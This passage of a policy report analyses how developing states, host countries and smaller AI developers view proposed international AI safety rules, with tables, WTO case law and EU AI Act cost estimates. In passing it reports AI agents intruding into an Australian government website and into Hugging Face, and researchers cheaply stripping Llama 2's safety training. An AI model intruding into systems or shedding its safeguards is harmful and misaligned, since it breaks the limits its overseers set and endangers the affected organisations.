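For now, other governments are making most of the proposals. They include Finland and Norway, which led the Call for Control, and Singapore. None of the three has a frontier developer to protect, so they have much less to gain from using safety as a pretext. The rules they want would also place a fairly small burden on them. Their proposals therefore fall between the two kinds in the table, and should probably make a neutral government slightly more trusting.

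### A share in writing the rules

Wagner's demand has wide support among countries that have had little part in AI governance. Before the Geneva Dialogue, Morocco's UN ambassador, Omar Hilale, said that 118 countries take part in none of the major international AI governance initiatives and only seven take part in all of them, according to iAfrica. Hilale co-chairs a UN group on AI with the United States, so he is hardly hostile to Washington. He warned that "exclusive clubs" would keep writing the rules if the Dialogue failed.

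His figures match a 2024 count by the UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI. The body examined seven initiatives outside the UN: the OECD's AI principles, the G20's AI principles, the drafting of the Council of Europe's convention, a declaration by the Global Partnership on AI, a G7 ministers' statement, and the declarations from the Bletchley and Seoul summits. The 118 states absent from all seven included 48 of Africa's 54.

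One of the texts came from the G7, so at most seven countries could have taken part in all of them, which makes the figure of seven less striking. The absence of 118 states, 61 per cent of the UN's members, is more serious, but that count is getting old. Many more countries have since endorsed the New Delhi declaration or sent delegations to Geneva, though they could still be absent when a smaller group drafts binding rules. After their summit in September, the United States and China agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other, which so far includes no other country.

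Helping to draft the rules would let a suspicious government check the proposer's motives more easily. Its negotiators could ask for the evidence behind a threshold and object to a clause that mainly helped the proposer's companies. A proposer that only wants an advantage would also lose by sharing control, so giving Congo or Morocco a real vote would work much like the costly offer in the calculation. Sharing control would slow decisions, however, as in the talks on autonomous weapons, where every state can block a decision.

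### Whose risks count

Even a sincere proposer may write rules that address its own fears and overlook other people's. In *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms*, Orembo (2026) distinguishes between model risks, which come from a system's capabilities, and deployment risks, which arise when institutions use it. Orembo, who sits on the committee developing Kenya's AI policy, considers the concern with deception, cyberattacks and biological weapons legitimate. But she thinks the most common harms in Africa are more ordinary, such as credit scores that exclude informal workers, automated welfare decisions that nobody can appeal, and medical translation that fails in local languages. The UN's scientific panel has described systems that translated "antibiotics" as "insecticides", a mistake that a model could make even if it passed every frontier safety test.

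She also argues that the usual safety measures depend on institutions that many countries lack. A transparency report can change a company's behaviour when regulators, courts and journalists act on it, but it may have no effect where they are weak. This is a good argument against copying European or American rules into a treaty for everyone. It is a weaker argument against requiring developers to test models before release, because a developer in California could run those tests regardless of how well Kenya's courts work.

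Several governments expressed similar doubts in Geneva. According to Orembo, a Pakistani delegate said that a small group of countries and companies was writing the safety standards, and South Africa wanted frameworks that reflect conditions in developing countries. Costa Rica's science minister said that when a few countries hold the AI infrastructure, they also hold most of the evidence about its risks. A government without that evidence can't easily check whether a claimed danger is real, so it depends even more on judging who is making the claim.

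Critics from developing countries often want stricter rules than the safety agenda offers. *Southern civil society groups call for fair AI governance* (Lean, 2026) describes a joint statement in which two networks denounced the emerging AI order as lacking legitimacy. They called for a global moratorium on selling and using systems that pose a high risk to human rights, including remote biometric recognition, spyware and autonomous weapons, and for a binding UN treaty on human rights violations by companies. They also wanted responsibilities to differ between rich and poor countries. These groups don't speak for governments, some of which buy the systems the moratorium would cover. But their statement is evidence that critics can distrust the safety agenda without opposing regulation.

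The usual reply to the African criticism is that catastrophic risks cross borders. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the scientific panel, told the Security Council that it faced a threat none of its members could contain alone. A modest example has already occurred in Australia, where the prime minister disclosed on the day of the session that an OpenAI agent had got into a government website in June and accessed files that weren't public. Australia has no frontier developer, and no law on how its agencies use AI would have prevented the intrusion. A more serious failure, such as a model that helped someone start a pandemic, would probably do the most damage in countries with the weakest hospitals.

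That reply shows why an African government should want strict rules for frontier developers, but not why it should accept duties itself. It also doesn't justify putting frontier risks first in everything. Testing duties would fall mainly on American and Chinese companies, so the two agendas compete less for money than for the attention of negotiators and the few available evaluators. A treaty that also funded tests in African languages would address some of the harms Orembo describes without taking much away from frontier safety.

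Restrictions adopted for safety can also leave other people less safe. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Clément Delangue, its co-founder, told the Council that Hugging Face had used a Chinese model to defend itself because comparable American tools were more restricted. A country cut off from the best models could face the same problem during an attack. *AI global governance needs China to sign on*, a column in The Indian Express by a technology policy adviser, recommends that India join any open framework but accept oversight only if it gets fair access to computing power and models.

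### The WTO's test for disguised restrictions

Trade lawyers have long had to separate real safety rules from protectionism. Article XX of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade lets a WTO member break its ordinary trade obligations for certain purposes, such as protecting human life or health. When another member complains, a panel examines the measure in two stages:

1. It asks whether the measure serves a permitted purpose. For health, the measure must be "necessary", so the panel considers how much it contributes, how much trade it restricts, and whether a less restrictive alternative was reasonably available.
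2. It asks whether the government applies the measure in a way that amounts to arbitrary or unjustifiable discrimination between countries where the same conditions prevail, or to a disguised restriction on trade.

A WTO panel can judge a measure by its design and by how officials apply it, without having to discover what ministers privately wanted. The United States banned shrimp from countries that didn't require their boats to protect sea turtles in much the same way as American boats did. India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand complained. In 1998, the WTO's Appellate Body accepted that protecting turtles was a legitimate aim but ruled against how the United States had applied the ban. American officials had negotiated seriously with some countries in the Americas but not with the four complainants, and they had given Caribbean countries three years to adapt while others got four months.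 The United States then offered to negotiate and accepted different methods that protected turtles equally well, and in 2001 the Appellate Body upheld the revised policy.

The WTO's food safety agreement also includes a consistency test. Australia banned imports of fresh salmon to keep out fish diseases, but it let in herring for bait and live ornamental fish, which posed at least as much risk. The Appellate Body treated this difference as a sign of a disguised restriction on trade. Asking whether a government tolerates the same danger elsewhere is a useful check on almost any safety claim.

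Similar questions would separate the AI measures fairly well:

| Measure | Distinction it draws | Question for a panel |
|---|---|---|
| AI Diffusion Rule | Japan and South Korea on one side, Mexico and Portugal on the other | Does the risk of smuggling differ enough to justify separate tiers? |
| Sales of H200 chips to China | Chips that bring the US government a 25% share | How does the payment reduce any danger? |
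| June 2026 order on Anthropic's models | Americans and foreign nationals | Would checks on individual users have worked as well? |
| A duty to test every model above 10^25 FLOP | None by nationality | Do the tests catch enough to justify their cost? |

The last measure would probably pass, but even if it formally treats everyone equally, latecomers could still object that it applies to them at a different stage of development.

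WTO law is unlikely to settle such disputes. Article XXI, the national security exception, lets a member take action it "considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests in certain circumstances, including an emergency in international relations. Unlike Article XX, it has no language about disguised restrictions. A panel decided in 2019 that it could review whether an emergency existed, but the United States maintains that only the member concerned can judge. It took that position when China opened a dispute over US chip controls in December 2022. The Appellate Body has also been unable to hear cases since December 2019, because the United States has blocked new appointments, so a government that loses a case can leave it unresolved by appealing.

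Online access to a model fits WTO rules even less well. The agreement on goods covers chips, but a model that people use over the internet is more like a service. The WTO's services agreement mainly protects foreign suppliers, so India would have little basis to complain that an American supplier had stopped serving Indian citizens.

Negotiators could still write the test into an AI treaty. The UN's climate convention, the model for Singapore's proposal, already has a provision that climate measures should not be a disguised restriction on trade. It has had little practical effect, partly because it uses the word "should" and no tribunal enforces it. An AI version would be stronger if a member that restricted chips or models on safety grounds had to publish its reasons and answer questions from an independent panel. The United States would very likely refuse to let such a panel overrule it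 on security, but it might accept one that could only publish an opinion. To win, a complainant such as Congo would have to show that a less restrictive safeguard works equally well, and it would need people who can test the models to do so.

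## How technical capacity changes a state's objections

India, Pakistan and the Democratic Republic of the Congo all distrust the countries that lead in AI, but they would give up very different things by accepting binding rules. A limit on training could affect India within a few years but probably wouldn't affect Congo for decades. Technical capacity largely determines which obligations would affect a country, which objection its government puts first, and what it could withhold if it dislikes the terms.

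### Where AI computing is

Researchers at Oxford University counted AI data centres in 32 countries in 2025, about a sixth of the UN's membership. Companies have built more since, so the number is probably higher now.

Counts of all data centres, including those that only store files or host websites, are less useful. *The Differentiated Global South* (Cai and Guan, 2026), a report from Fudan University in Shanghai, cites a commercial directory that lists 4,438 data centres in the United States, about 500 each in Germany and the United Kingdom, 369 in China and about 260 in the whole of Africa. China has fewer data centres than Germany but trains far more powerful models, so the number of buildings is a poor guide to the chips inside them.

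Private AI investment is even more concentrated. The United States received $285.9 billion of the $344.7 billion invested in 2025, or 83 per cent, while China received $12.4 billion. These figures exclude public spending, which matters a lot in China and the Gulf.

A country can also host computing it doesn't control. Microsoft has expanded its cloud services in Indonesia, Kenya and South Africa, and Huawei and Alibaba supply computing across South-East Asia, the Middle East and Africa. *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI* (Joshi, 2026) cites a finding that Nvidia supplied the GPUs for 52 per cent of the infrastructure projects that one American think tank tracked worldwide.

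Joshi also describes a February 2026 agreement between the Emirati state-owned group G42, an Abu Dhabi university and the American chip company Cerebras to build an eight-exaflop supercomputer in India. Its peak speed would be 8 × 10^18 operations a second. If that figure refers to the usual 16-bit format and the machine sustained 40 per cent of it, a training run could reach the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP in about 36 days. India would have to register the site and admit the inspectors, even though the project uses Emirati money and American chips.

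### Four groups of states

| Group | Examples | Duties that would change most | Leading objection | What it could withhold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users with almost no AI computing | Malawi, Moldova | Deployment | Compliance cost and lost access to foreign models | Its signature |
| Hosts of large data centres | Ireland, Norway | Territory | Lost investment and intrusive inspections | Sites, electricity and access for inspectors |
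| Builders of national models | India, the United Arab Emirates | Training | Lost policy choices | Its own restraint |
| Holders of a critical supply | The Netherlands, South Korea | Territory, especially controls on chips and equipment | Lost sales and entanglement in the US-China rivalry | Machines, chips or parts |

A single user state has almost no bargaining power, but user states make up most of the UN's members, so a treaty could hardly be called global without them.

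States that host data centres have more influence, because a developer that wants to evade the rules needs somewhere to put its chips. If a treaty opened Irish data centres to inspection but not Malaysian ones, some developers would have a reason to build in Malaysia, even if they only wanted to protect trade secrets. Ireland would then lose investment, and Malaysia would gain by staying out. R, the harm a state avoids through its own membership, is well above zero for both countries.

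A state that builds its own AI models has leverage mainly because it can refuse to limit their development. That refusal matters little while its models are far behind the frontier, but it matters more as they improve. The state could also publish the weights of a powerful model, and nobody could then recall them.

The Netherlands has a different kind of power because the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the most advanced chips. South Korean companies make most of the fast memory that AI chips need, and Taiwan's TSMC manufactures most of the chips themselves. A supplier could slow even a frontier developer by refusing to sell, though chips already in use would keep working. But the Dutch government is not entirely free to decide where ASML sells its machines. Under American pressure, it has kept the most advanced ones out of China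 since 2019. Taiwan is not a UN member, so a UN convention would need a special arrangement to bind it.

### Two studies of what governments want

Cai and Guan classify developing countries by their capability and by their "normative orientation", meaning what a government mainly wants from AI governance. The method has three steps:

1. They assess capability in five areas: infrastructure, research, capital and industry, skilled people, and institutions. Using hard data from at least two or three of these areas, they place a country in a low, medium or medium-high tier. They have no high tier, because virtually no country in the group comes close to the United States or China across the board.
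2. They read policy documents, budgets and international partnerships to see whether a government puts development, compliance with safety rules, sovereignty or regional cooperation first.
3. They check the two results against each other and allow for countries that behave differently on different issues.

One classification divides states into four types. Development-first states, such as Kenya and Nigeria, want AI for farming, health and schools. Rule-balancing states, such as Singapore and Indonesia, prefer flexible regional guidelines. Sovereignty-shaping states, such as India, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates, want their own computing and rules. External-embedding states, such as the Pacific islands, mostly adopt templates from the EU, UNESCO or regional bodies because they have few specialists to write their own.

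Cai and Guan assume that capability is the main cause of a government's choices, so their matrix can illustrate that idea but not test it. Their country types also predict little about who signed the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models. The first signatories included Kenya, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, which belong to three different types, but not India, which belongs to the same type as the Emirates. A more useful finding is that developing countries have the most influence in forums such as the General Assembly, whose decisions aren't binding, and the least in the bodies that write technical standards and set export controls.

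For *Pragmatic pluralism*, a study from Cambridge's Bennett School of Public Policy, Turobov, Coyle and Harding (2025) examined 327 documents from 2015 to 2024: 99 from the African Union, 85 from the South-East Asian association ASEAN, 72 from the Asia-Pacific forum APEC and 71 from the G20. A language model first coded the documents by theme. The researchers then checked the quotations and developed the themes by hand, and used network analysis to map the links between them.

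All four bodies prioritized the same ten themes, which include the digital economy, education, jobs, gender equality and climate policy. None of the ten is specifically about catastrophic risk or testing frontier models, although one, "transformative AI", could touch on both. The sample ends before the incidents of 2026. The documents also reflect more than the views of smaller states, because the United States and China belong to both APEC and the G20.

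Turobov and colleagues also argue that different rules can achieve the same goal, which they call functional equivalence. To reduce bias, for example, APEC tests rules in supervised experiments, while the African Union wants datasets that represent Africans. Turobov and colleagues conclude that the outcomes converge, but policy documents show only what the bodies intended, not whether any system became less biased. Functional equivalence is also easier to apply to deployment duties than to a compute limit, because a training run either exceeds the limit or stays within it.

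### India's position

On 21 September 2026, the day the Call came out, unnamed sources in India's IT ministry said the country had no reason to pause its AI research because it was not at the frontier. According to CNA's *‘Neither feasible nor desirable’*, they saw the problem as one of frontier models and said India was concentrating on applications and on models suited to its own needs. Business Standard's *No reason for India to slow AI push, focus is on applications* (2026) reports that they were also concerned about AI safety and pointed to an existing duty to report incidents to the authorities. Kumari adds that the government is tightening the rules on when and how to report them.

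Ravi Venkatesan, who founded an Indian research institute, told CNA that restraint at home would not stop foreign companies from selling AI to Indian customers and would only slow Indian firms and workers. This reasoning fits a country whose R is close to zero. It is a good argument against India pausing alone, but a weaker one against a treaty that also limited American and Chinese developers. It will weaken further if one of the 20 national models the government is supporting approaches the frontier, because officials will no longer be able to say that the problem lies in other countries.

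Indian officials also want regulation. In July, S. Krishnan, the top civil servant in the IT ministry, said the time had probably come for a separate AI law, according to The Pioneer's *Time has come for separate AI law, says IT Secretary* (2026). Later that month he noted that the United States, once the loudest opponent of AI regulation, was now regulating access to some frontier models. IANS's *India working on balanced AI regulatory framework with safeguards, innovation in focus* (2026) quotes him as wanting a "well-calibrated set of rules" that doesn't stifle innovation.

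India's main demand of other countries is to be consulted. After the American and Chinese presidents agreed in September to a dialogue on AI, Sudeep Shrivastava, chief operating officer of the IndiaAI Mission, said India and others must take part in the consultations that produce safety rules. *India must be part of AI safety regulation talks* (Ayush, 2026) reports that he also saw a dire need for guardrails after the attack on Hugging Face. At the same event, Mayank Vatsa, a professor at IIT Jodhpur, complained that India had not produced a single AI safety benchmark. Without its own tests, India would have to argue mostly from other countries' evidence in the consultations.

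India doesn't appear to have officially explained its absence from the Call's first list. The ministry's sources were answering a question about a pause, and the Call doesn't ask for one. Indian officials don't appear to have ruled out any of the Call's three demands, and India already requires some incident reporting at home. India may still be absent because of its AI ambitions, or because Finland and Norway led the initiative and India wants a part in shaping the rules. It may also have signed later. The Independent Singapore's *AI incident reporting is one way for countries to strengthen safety cooperation* reports that nine more countries followed the first group but doesn't name them. At the beginning of October, a column in The Indian Express was still urging India to support the Call.

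### Why Singapore, Kenya and the United Arab Emirates could sign

In explaining his decision, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said he wants the country to benefit from AI but thinks effective safeguards need international cooperation because the risks cross borders, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. In October he suggested that interested countries start with a pilot scheme for reporting AI incidents, including near misses, as airlines do. Singapore has the specialists to run such a scheme and hosts enough computing to have incidents to report.

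Kenya has much less technical capacity. Cai and Guan cite figures showing that about 35 per cent of its people use the internet. The text published by the President of Finland calls for stronger oversight "without widening the gap between countries in access to the benefits of AI". Kenya would probably gain more from the promised access to evaluation than lose from tests on models made in California.

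The United Arab Emirates' position is harder to explain by capacity, because it has more to lose than either of them. In 2023, a state-funded institute in Abu Dhabi released Falcon 180B, a 180-billion-parameter model trained on 3.5 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of thumb, training it took about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, so the strictest draft treaty, which bans training above 10^24, would have prohibited it. The Emirates still signed the Call, which required little of them because it sets no limit on training. They may also benefit from a reputation for responsible use, since they depend on American chips and sell computing abroad, as in the deal with India.

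### Do aspiring builders resist most?

The Emirati signature counts against the idea that countries hoping to build their own large models resist limits on training most strongly. The reasoning behind that idea is that these countries would have to give up their plans, whereas users have no training to give up, and hosts and suppliers can earn money from training done by others.

To test this, the table sorts the Call's first 20 signatories into the four groups. It counts as absentees the countries that signed the 2024 Seoul statement on severe AI risks but were not among those 20. The table excludes the United States because it has frontier developers. A country that fits several groups appears in whichever of them is lowest in the table.

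| Group | First signatories of the Call | Seoul signatories missing from the first list |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Bahrain, Estonia, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, South Africa, Türkiye | Chile, Indonesia, Mexico, New Zealand, Nigeria, the Philippines, Rwanda, Ukraine |
| Hosts | Australia, Denmark, Finland, Iceland, Ireland, Norway, Singapore | None |
| Builders | Canada, Spain, the United Arab Emirates | France, India, Israel, Italy, Saudi Arabia, Switzerland, the United Kingdom |
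| Critical suppliers | Germany, the Netherlands | Japan, South Korea |

The table does not compare the groups fairly. Only three of the ten builders signed the Call, compared with half of the users and all of the hosts, which appears to support the hypothesis. But 11 of the Call's first signatories had not signed the Seoul statement, while every country in the right-hand column had. The table therefore leaves out well over a hundred other countries that did not sign the Call, most of them users.

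A fairer comparison includes only the 26 countries that signed in Seoul, since all of them had already acknowledged the danger. Of these, three of the ten builders were on the Call's first list, along with two of the ten users, two of the four suppliers and both hosts. The builders no longer stand out, as 30 per cent of them signed, against 38 per cent (six of 16) of the other three groups combined. If one more builder had signed, the builders would have had the higher share.

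Sorting states into these groups requires judgement. Finland and Latvia have trained smaller models of their own, and counting them as builders would weaken the hypothesis further. The United Kingdom is hard to classify because Google DeepMind, which trains frontier models there, has an American owner.

The sample can't settle the question, because governments chose whether to sign, and a government's absence from the list doesn't mean it refused. France was missing from the first list but launched the Paris Call seven weeks later. President Macron had meanwhile told the General Assembly that every region should develop its own computing power and models and be able to audit the systems it uses, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes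 that the Call doesn't specify technical thresholds. A state that builds its own models could therefore sign it and still reject a compute limit.

Wealth explains the first list at least as well as capacity does. Of the 20 countries on the list, 15 had high incomes by the World Bank's 2025 classification, compared with about a third of the UN's members. The difference is smaller among the Seoul signatories, where seven of the 17 high-income countries were on the list, compared with two of the nine others. Richer governments have more diplomats to handle a new text at short notice, so wealth may partly reflect administrative capacity. Geography matters too, since Finland and Norway led the initiative and four of the other 18 countries are their Nordic or Baltic neighbours.

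Ties to Washington explain less about which governments support international oversight. On 15 November, ten countries signed the San Francisco Declaration, a US-led agreement on protecting AI supply chains, according to IANS's *India, Australia sign AI security declaration amid growing competition over advanced tech* (2026). The signatories included Australia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, which were among the first to support the Call, and India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, South Korea and the United Kingdom, which were not on its first list. Mint's *India joins US-led pact to safeguard AI supply chains from China* adds that Germany and the Netherlands, both early supporters of the Call, were expected to sign the declaration the following week. Cooperating with the United States on chips evidently doesn't prevent a government from supporting international oversight, though it may make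 some governments more cautious.

The Paris Call offers a second, even smaller sample. Two of its first six government signatories, Canada and France, have their own AI developers. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) promises strict compliance with safety standards that "competent national authorities" establish or recognise. A government with its own developer can accept that more easily than a limit set by foreigners, because it decides which standards apply. After the Paris meeting, Japan's prime minister similarly stressed that states could monitor models in different ways, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026).

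The best evidence that builders resist limits on training is therefore the statements by India's officials and the fact that builders have more training that a limit could restrict. A vote on a specific limit, such as 10^24 FLOP, would be a much better test than any of these signatures.

### Why users fear losing access more than losing the freedom to train

Malawi is unlikely to miss the right to train a frontier-scale model, but it could suffer quickly if it lost access to models that others have trained. A clinic or ministry can use such a model in two ways. It can send questions over the internet to a model on the developer's computers, which is cheap and easy, but the developer or its government can end the service overnight. Or it can use an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run.

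Running an open-weight model is far cheaper than training one. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so it fits on two chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. At $2 an hour per chip, running it costs about $35,000 a year. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would need at least 13 such chips and cost about $230,000 a year. Each figure covers only one running copy, which can serve a limited number of people at once.

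Cai and Guan warn that a model that is free to download still costs money to use. Running it requires chips and skilled staff. Most developers don't publish their training data, so outsiders can adapt a model but can't fully audit it. Licences also vary. DeepSeek's models come with few commercial conditions, while Meta's Llama licence restricts services with more than 700 million monthly users, which is unlikely to affect any Malawian company.

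An open-weight model gives a user state some security, because nobody can switch off a copy that is already on its own machines. Builders value this too. Kumari reports that after some companies restricted access to their models in India, the investor Aakrit Vaish thought this could push Indian start-ups towards open models. The security fades with time, though, because a country that can't train a replacement depends on developers continuing to publish new open-weight models.

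Malawi depends on open-weight models from American and Chinese developers, and a safety treaty could restrict their release. If those developers could no longer publish their strongest models, Malawi would lose access to those models whether or not it joined. It therefore has good reason to oppose such a clause during the negotiations, but little reason to stay out once the treaty is in force. If members kept access to models that outsiders couldn't get, Malawi's dependence would become a reason to join.

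## What non-frontier developers object to and what they accept

A government that joined an AI agreement would have to enforce it on the companies in its territory, and those companies would tell it their views well before it signed. Non-frontier developers don't all want the same thing.

Most non-frontier developers are start-ups that build products on other companies' models. A firm in Bengaluru that adapts an American model to screen job applicants needs the model to stay available and cheap, and it needs to know who is responsible for the model's faults. Makers of open-weight models, such as Germany's Black Forest Labs and China's DeepSeek, lose control of a model once they publish it, so they worry about liability for what others do with the copies. National champions such as France's Mistral train large general models with political backing at home, and a training-compute threshold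 may already apply to them. These groups overlap; Mistral, for example, also publishes the weights of many of its models.

The main disagreement is about who should carry the duties. A start-up that uses another company's model has little to do if the rules apply to model developers, but it has to comply in the developer's place if they apply to whoever deploys the model.

Indian executives are divided too. Chetan Mangalwedhe, who runs TalentiFi-X, thinks a blanket AI law could burden start-ups that build on foreign models. He would keep rules for models voluntary until an Indian laboratory trains at frontier scale or a system causes serious harm in India, but he would make rules for uses such as hiring, credit and insurance binding now (Shinde, 2026, *As AI agents grow more autonomous, India faces a safety-regulation test*). Srinivas Padmanabhuni of AiEnsured wants an independent regulator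 that can demand tests and delay a release. He is a testing specialist, so his company would probably gain customers from such a law.

### What compliance costs a small firm

A compliance cost of €400,000 a year would take 20 per cent of revenue from a firm that earns €2 million, but only 0.002 per cent from one that earns €20 billion. The smaller firm might have to drop the product.

In the dispute over the EU's AI Act, Mueller (2021) estimated in *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* that the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years, and a small business with one high-risk product up to €400,000. High-risk systems include those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. Mueller worked for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that generally opposes strict technology regulation.

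Mueller took his numbers from a study by the Brussels think tank CEPS for the European Commission, and CEPS objected to how he used them. CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) explains that he had probably added the top estimate for setting up a quality management system (a set of procedures for controlling how a company designs, tests and documents its products), which was €330,000, to the €71,400 yearly cost of maintaining it. A firm would therefore pay about €400,000 only in the first year, and only if it had no such system already. Over five years the average would still be high, at about €137,000 a year, or 7 per cent of revenue for the €2 million firm.

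CEPS also thought Mueller had reached €31 billion by applying a 17 per cent compliance cost to all investment in AI, when the study assumed that only about a tenth of systems would be high-risk. A tenth of €31 billion is €3.1 billion, or €620 million a year. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) gives an upper estimate of €500 million a year, plus about €100 million for verification. Mueller's corrected total is close to the Commission's, but both draw on CEPS's work, so neither confirms the other.

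Mueller defended including the quality management system in his cost estimate. Commission staff replied that this would be "misleading" because most companies making AI systems already had one, according to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021). That is plausible for a manufacturer of medical devices, which needs such a system anyway, but much less so for a new firm that sells recruitment software. Mueller's figure is therefore probably most accurate for the firms that can least afford it.

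Industry groups still cite large estimates. The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, published in March 2026, cites a German AI Association study that puts annual costs at €300,000, made up of more than €200,000 for certification and €100,000 for staff. But all these figures are for high-risk uses of AI and don't cover the cost of testing a frontier model for dangerous capabilities. A firm with €2 million in revenue couldn't afford to train such a model. The estimates therefore justify caution about duties on deployment but give little reason to oppose duties on frontier training.

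The EU has since given smaller companies some relief. In July 2026 the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments to the Act, postponed most high-risk duties to December 2027 or August 2028. It also extended some concessions to companies with fewer than 750 employees and up to €150 million in turnover. The German AI Association (KIBV, 2026) had supported this extension because a company that has just outgrown the legal definition of a small or medium-sized enterprise still has the same trouble complying and raising money.

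The Commission expects simpler paperwork to save these mid-sized companies only about €2,000 per high-risk system. It expects about 1,250 companies to benefit, although its stated assumptions give about 520. ACT represents small app developers but has relied on Apple for much of its funding. Its *What European startups and SMEs should know* (2026) welcomes the changes but points out that postponing a deadline doesn't reduce the eventual cost of compliance. It also complains that the Omnibus gave no relief from the rules on general-purpose models.

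### Open-weight releases and modified models

Those rules have applied since August 2025. They require the developer of a general-purpose model to document it for regulators, give information to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data. A developer that releases a model under a free and open licence needs only the copyright policy and the training data summary. It loses this exemption if the model poses systemic risk, which the law presumes when training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP.

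Publishing the weights is not enough to qualify, because the Commission's guidelines of July 2025 also require a licence that lets people use, change and redistribute the model freely. Licences that allow only research don't count as open, nor do those that restrict services above a certain number of users, as Meta's Llama licence does. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, shows how much the exemption can cover. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, using 37 billion parameters for each token, which took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the threshold.

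The guidelines are lenient towards companies that modify models. A company becomes the legal provider of a modified model only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original. For a model trained with 10^25 FLOP, reaching that limit would mean spending nearly $5 million on chips at the prices used earlier. Typical adaptation takes far less computation, so the Bengaluru start-up would be well below the limit if it sold in Europe. A company above the limit has to document only its own changes, but if its product is high-risk, it still has the separate duties for such systems.

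This solves the start-ups' problem but weakens safety somewhat. In 2023, researchers removed the safety training from a large version of Meta's Llama 2 with less than $200 of computing. A rule based on compute won't catch changes like that, and a rule broad enough to catch them would also apply to thousands of small firms making harmless adjustments. Lawmakers could instead ban the deliberate removal of certain safeguards, such as those against biological weapons. That ban would burden hardly any legitimate businesses, but regulators would struggle to enforce it against anonymous users.

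A treaty could affect open-weight developers much more than the EU's rules do. *Donald Trump is trying to rename AI*, an opinion column in The Indian Express, proposes four binding duties for an international regime: independent testing above a compute threshold, incident reports, advance notice of large training runs, and a "verifiable capacity to suspend or withdraw" a dangerous system. An open-weight developer could comply with the first three, but not with the last once others had downloaded the model. Without an exception, that duty would effectively ban publishing the weights of any model it covered.

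### How Mistral and Aleph Alpha treated the AI Act

Europe's best-known model developers opposed binding rules before accepting them. In 2023 the European Parliament wanted the AI Act to impose duties on developers of large general models. Mistral and the German company Aleph Alpha lobbied against this, and Mistral argued that lawmakers should regulate applications rather than the underlying models. Cédric O, a former French digital minister, had become an adviser and shareholder at Mistral.

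In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy jointly proposed that developers of foundation models should follow codes of conduct, with no penalties at first. Mistral and Aleph Alpha therefore had their governments' support at a decisive moment. It is hard to say how much their lobbying contributed, since the French and German governments wanted strong domestic AI companies anyway. Smaller companies had reasons to want binding rules for these developers. The European Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology firms, wanted large model developers to carry their share of the duties so that the burden wouldn't fall on downstream firms.

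In December the negotiators agreed on a compromise that kept binding duties for all general-purpose models, with heavier ones above 10^25 FLOP and exemptions for open releases. Mistral and Aleph Alpha had failed to prevent binding duties but had limited them. Two months later Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, and some members of the European Parliament complained because they had heard the company described as Europe's independent champion. Aleph Alpha later stopped competing to build the largest models and concentrated on helping companies and public bodies use AI. A government that opposes a treaty to protect a domestic AI company may find that the company's business has changed a few years later.

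In July 2025 the Commission published a voluntary code of practice that developers can use to show they comply with the Act. Its transparency and copyright chapters apply to all general-purpose models, while its safety and security chapter is relevant only to models with systemic risk. Mistral's chief executive had signed a letter that month, along with executives from more than 40 other European companies, asking the EU to pause the Act. Yet Mistral was also the first company to announce that it would sign the code, according to Liberal.gr's *Η Meta απορρίπτει τις πιέσεις των Βρυξελλών για τους κανόνες Τεχνητής Νοημοσύνης*. These actions are consistent, because a company can try to delay a law and still want the easiest way to comply with it.

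Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) counted 26 early signatories. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) listed 28 full signatories in April 2026, but by 9 September the Commission listed 21. Eight little-known signatories, including Accexible, Lawise and Virtuo Turing, were no longer listed, and AI Studio Delta had joined. The Commission gave no reason. The eight may have lost interest, or may never have trained a general-purpose model and so did not need the code.

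The September list includes Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, but most of the companies on it are behind the frontier, such as Aleph Alpha, Black Forest Labs, Canada's Cohere and the small French developer Pleias. The safety chapter requires nothing of most of them because they have no model it applies to. Their position resembles that of states that endorse limits on frontier training but do none themselves. Mistral's signature is more informative, since outside estimates put its 2024 model Mistral Large 2 at about twice the threshold.

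The main holdouts objected to more than safety. xAI signed only the safety chapter of the EU's AI Code of Practice. It called the copyright provisions "clearly over-reach" and other parts "profoundly detrimental to innovation", according to The Decoder's *Google and xAI sign EU AI Code of Practice* (2025). Google signed in full but complained about copyright, slow approvals and the possible disclosure of trade secrets. Meta refused to sign, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. No Chinese developer has signed. Companies that refuse must still comply with the Act and may face closer scrutiny. Meta has since signed a separate code on labelling AI-generated content. About half of that code's signatories are small and recent companies, according to the European Commission. A treaty that covered only dangerous capabilities would avoid the copyright dispute.

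### What changed in the American state laws

California's 2024 bill SB 1047 would have covered models that took more than 10^26 FLOP and $100 million to train, which almost no start-up could afford. More than 100 start-ups still joined the investor Y Combinator in a letter against the bill. Google, Meta and OpenAI also opposed it.

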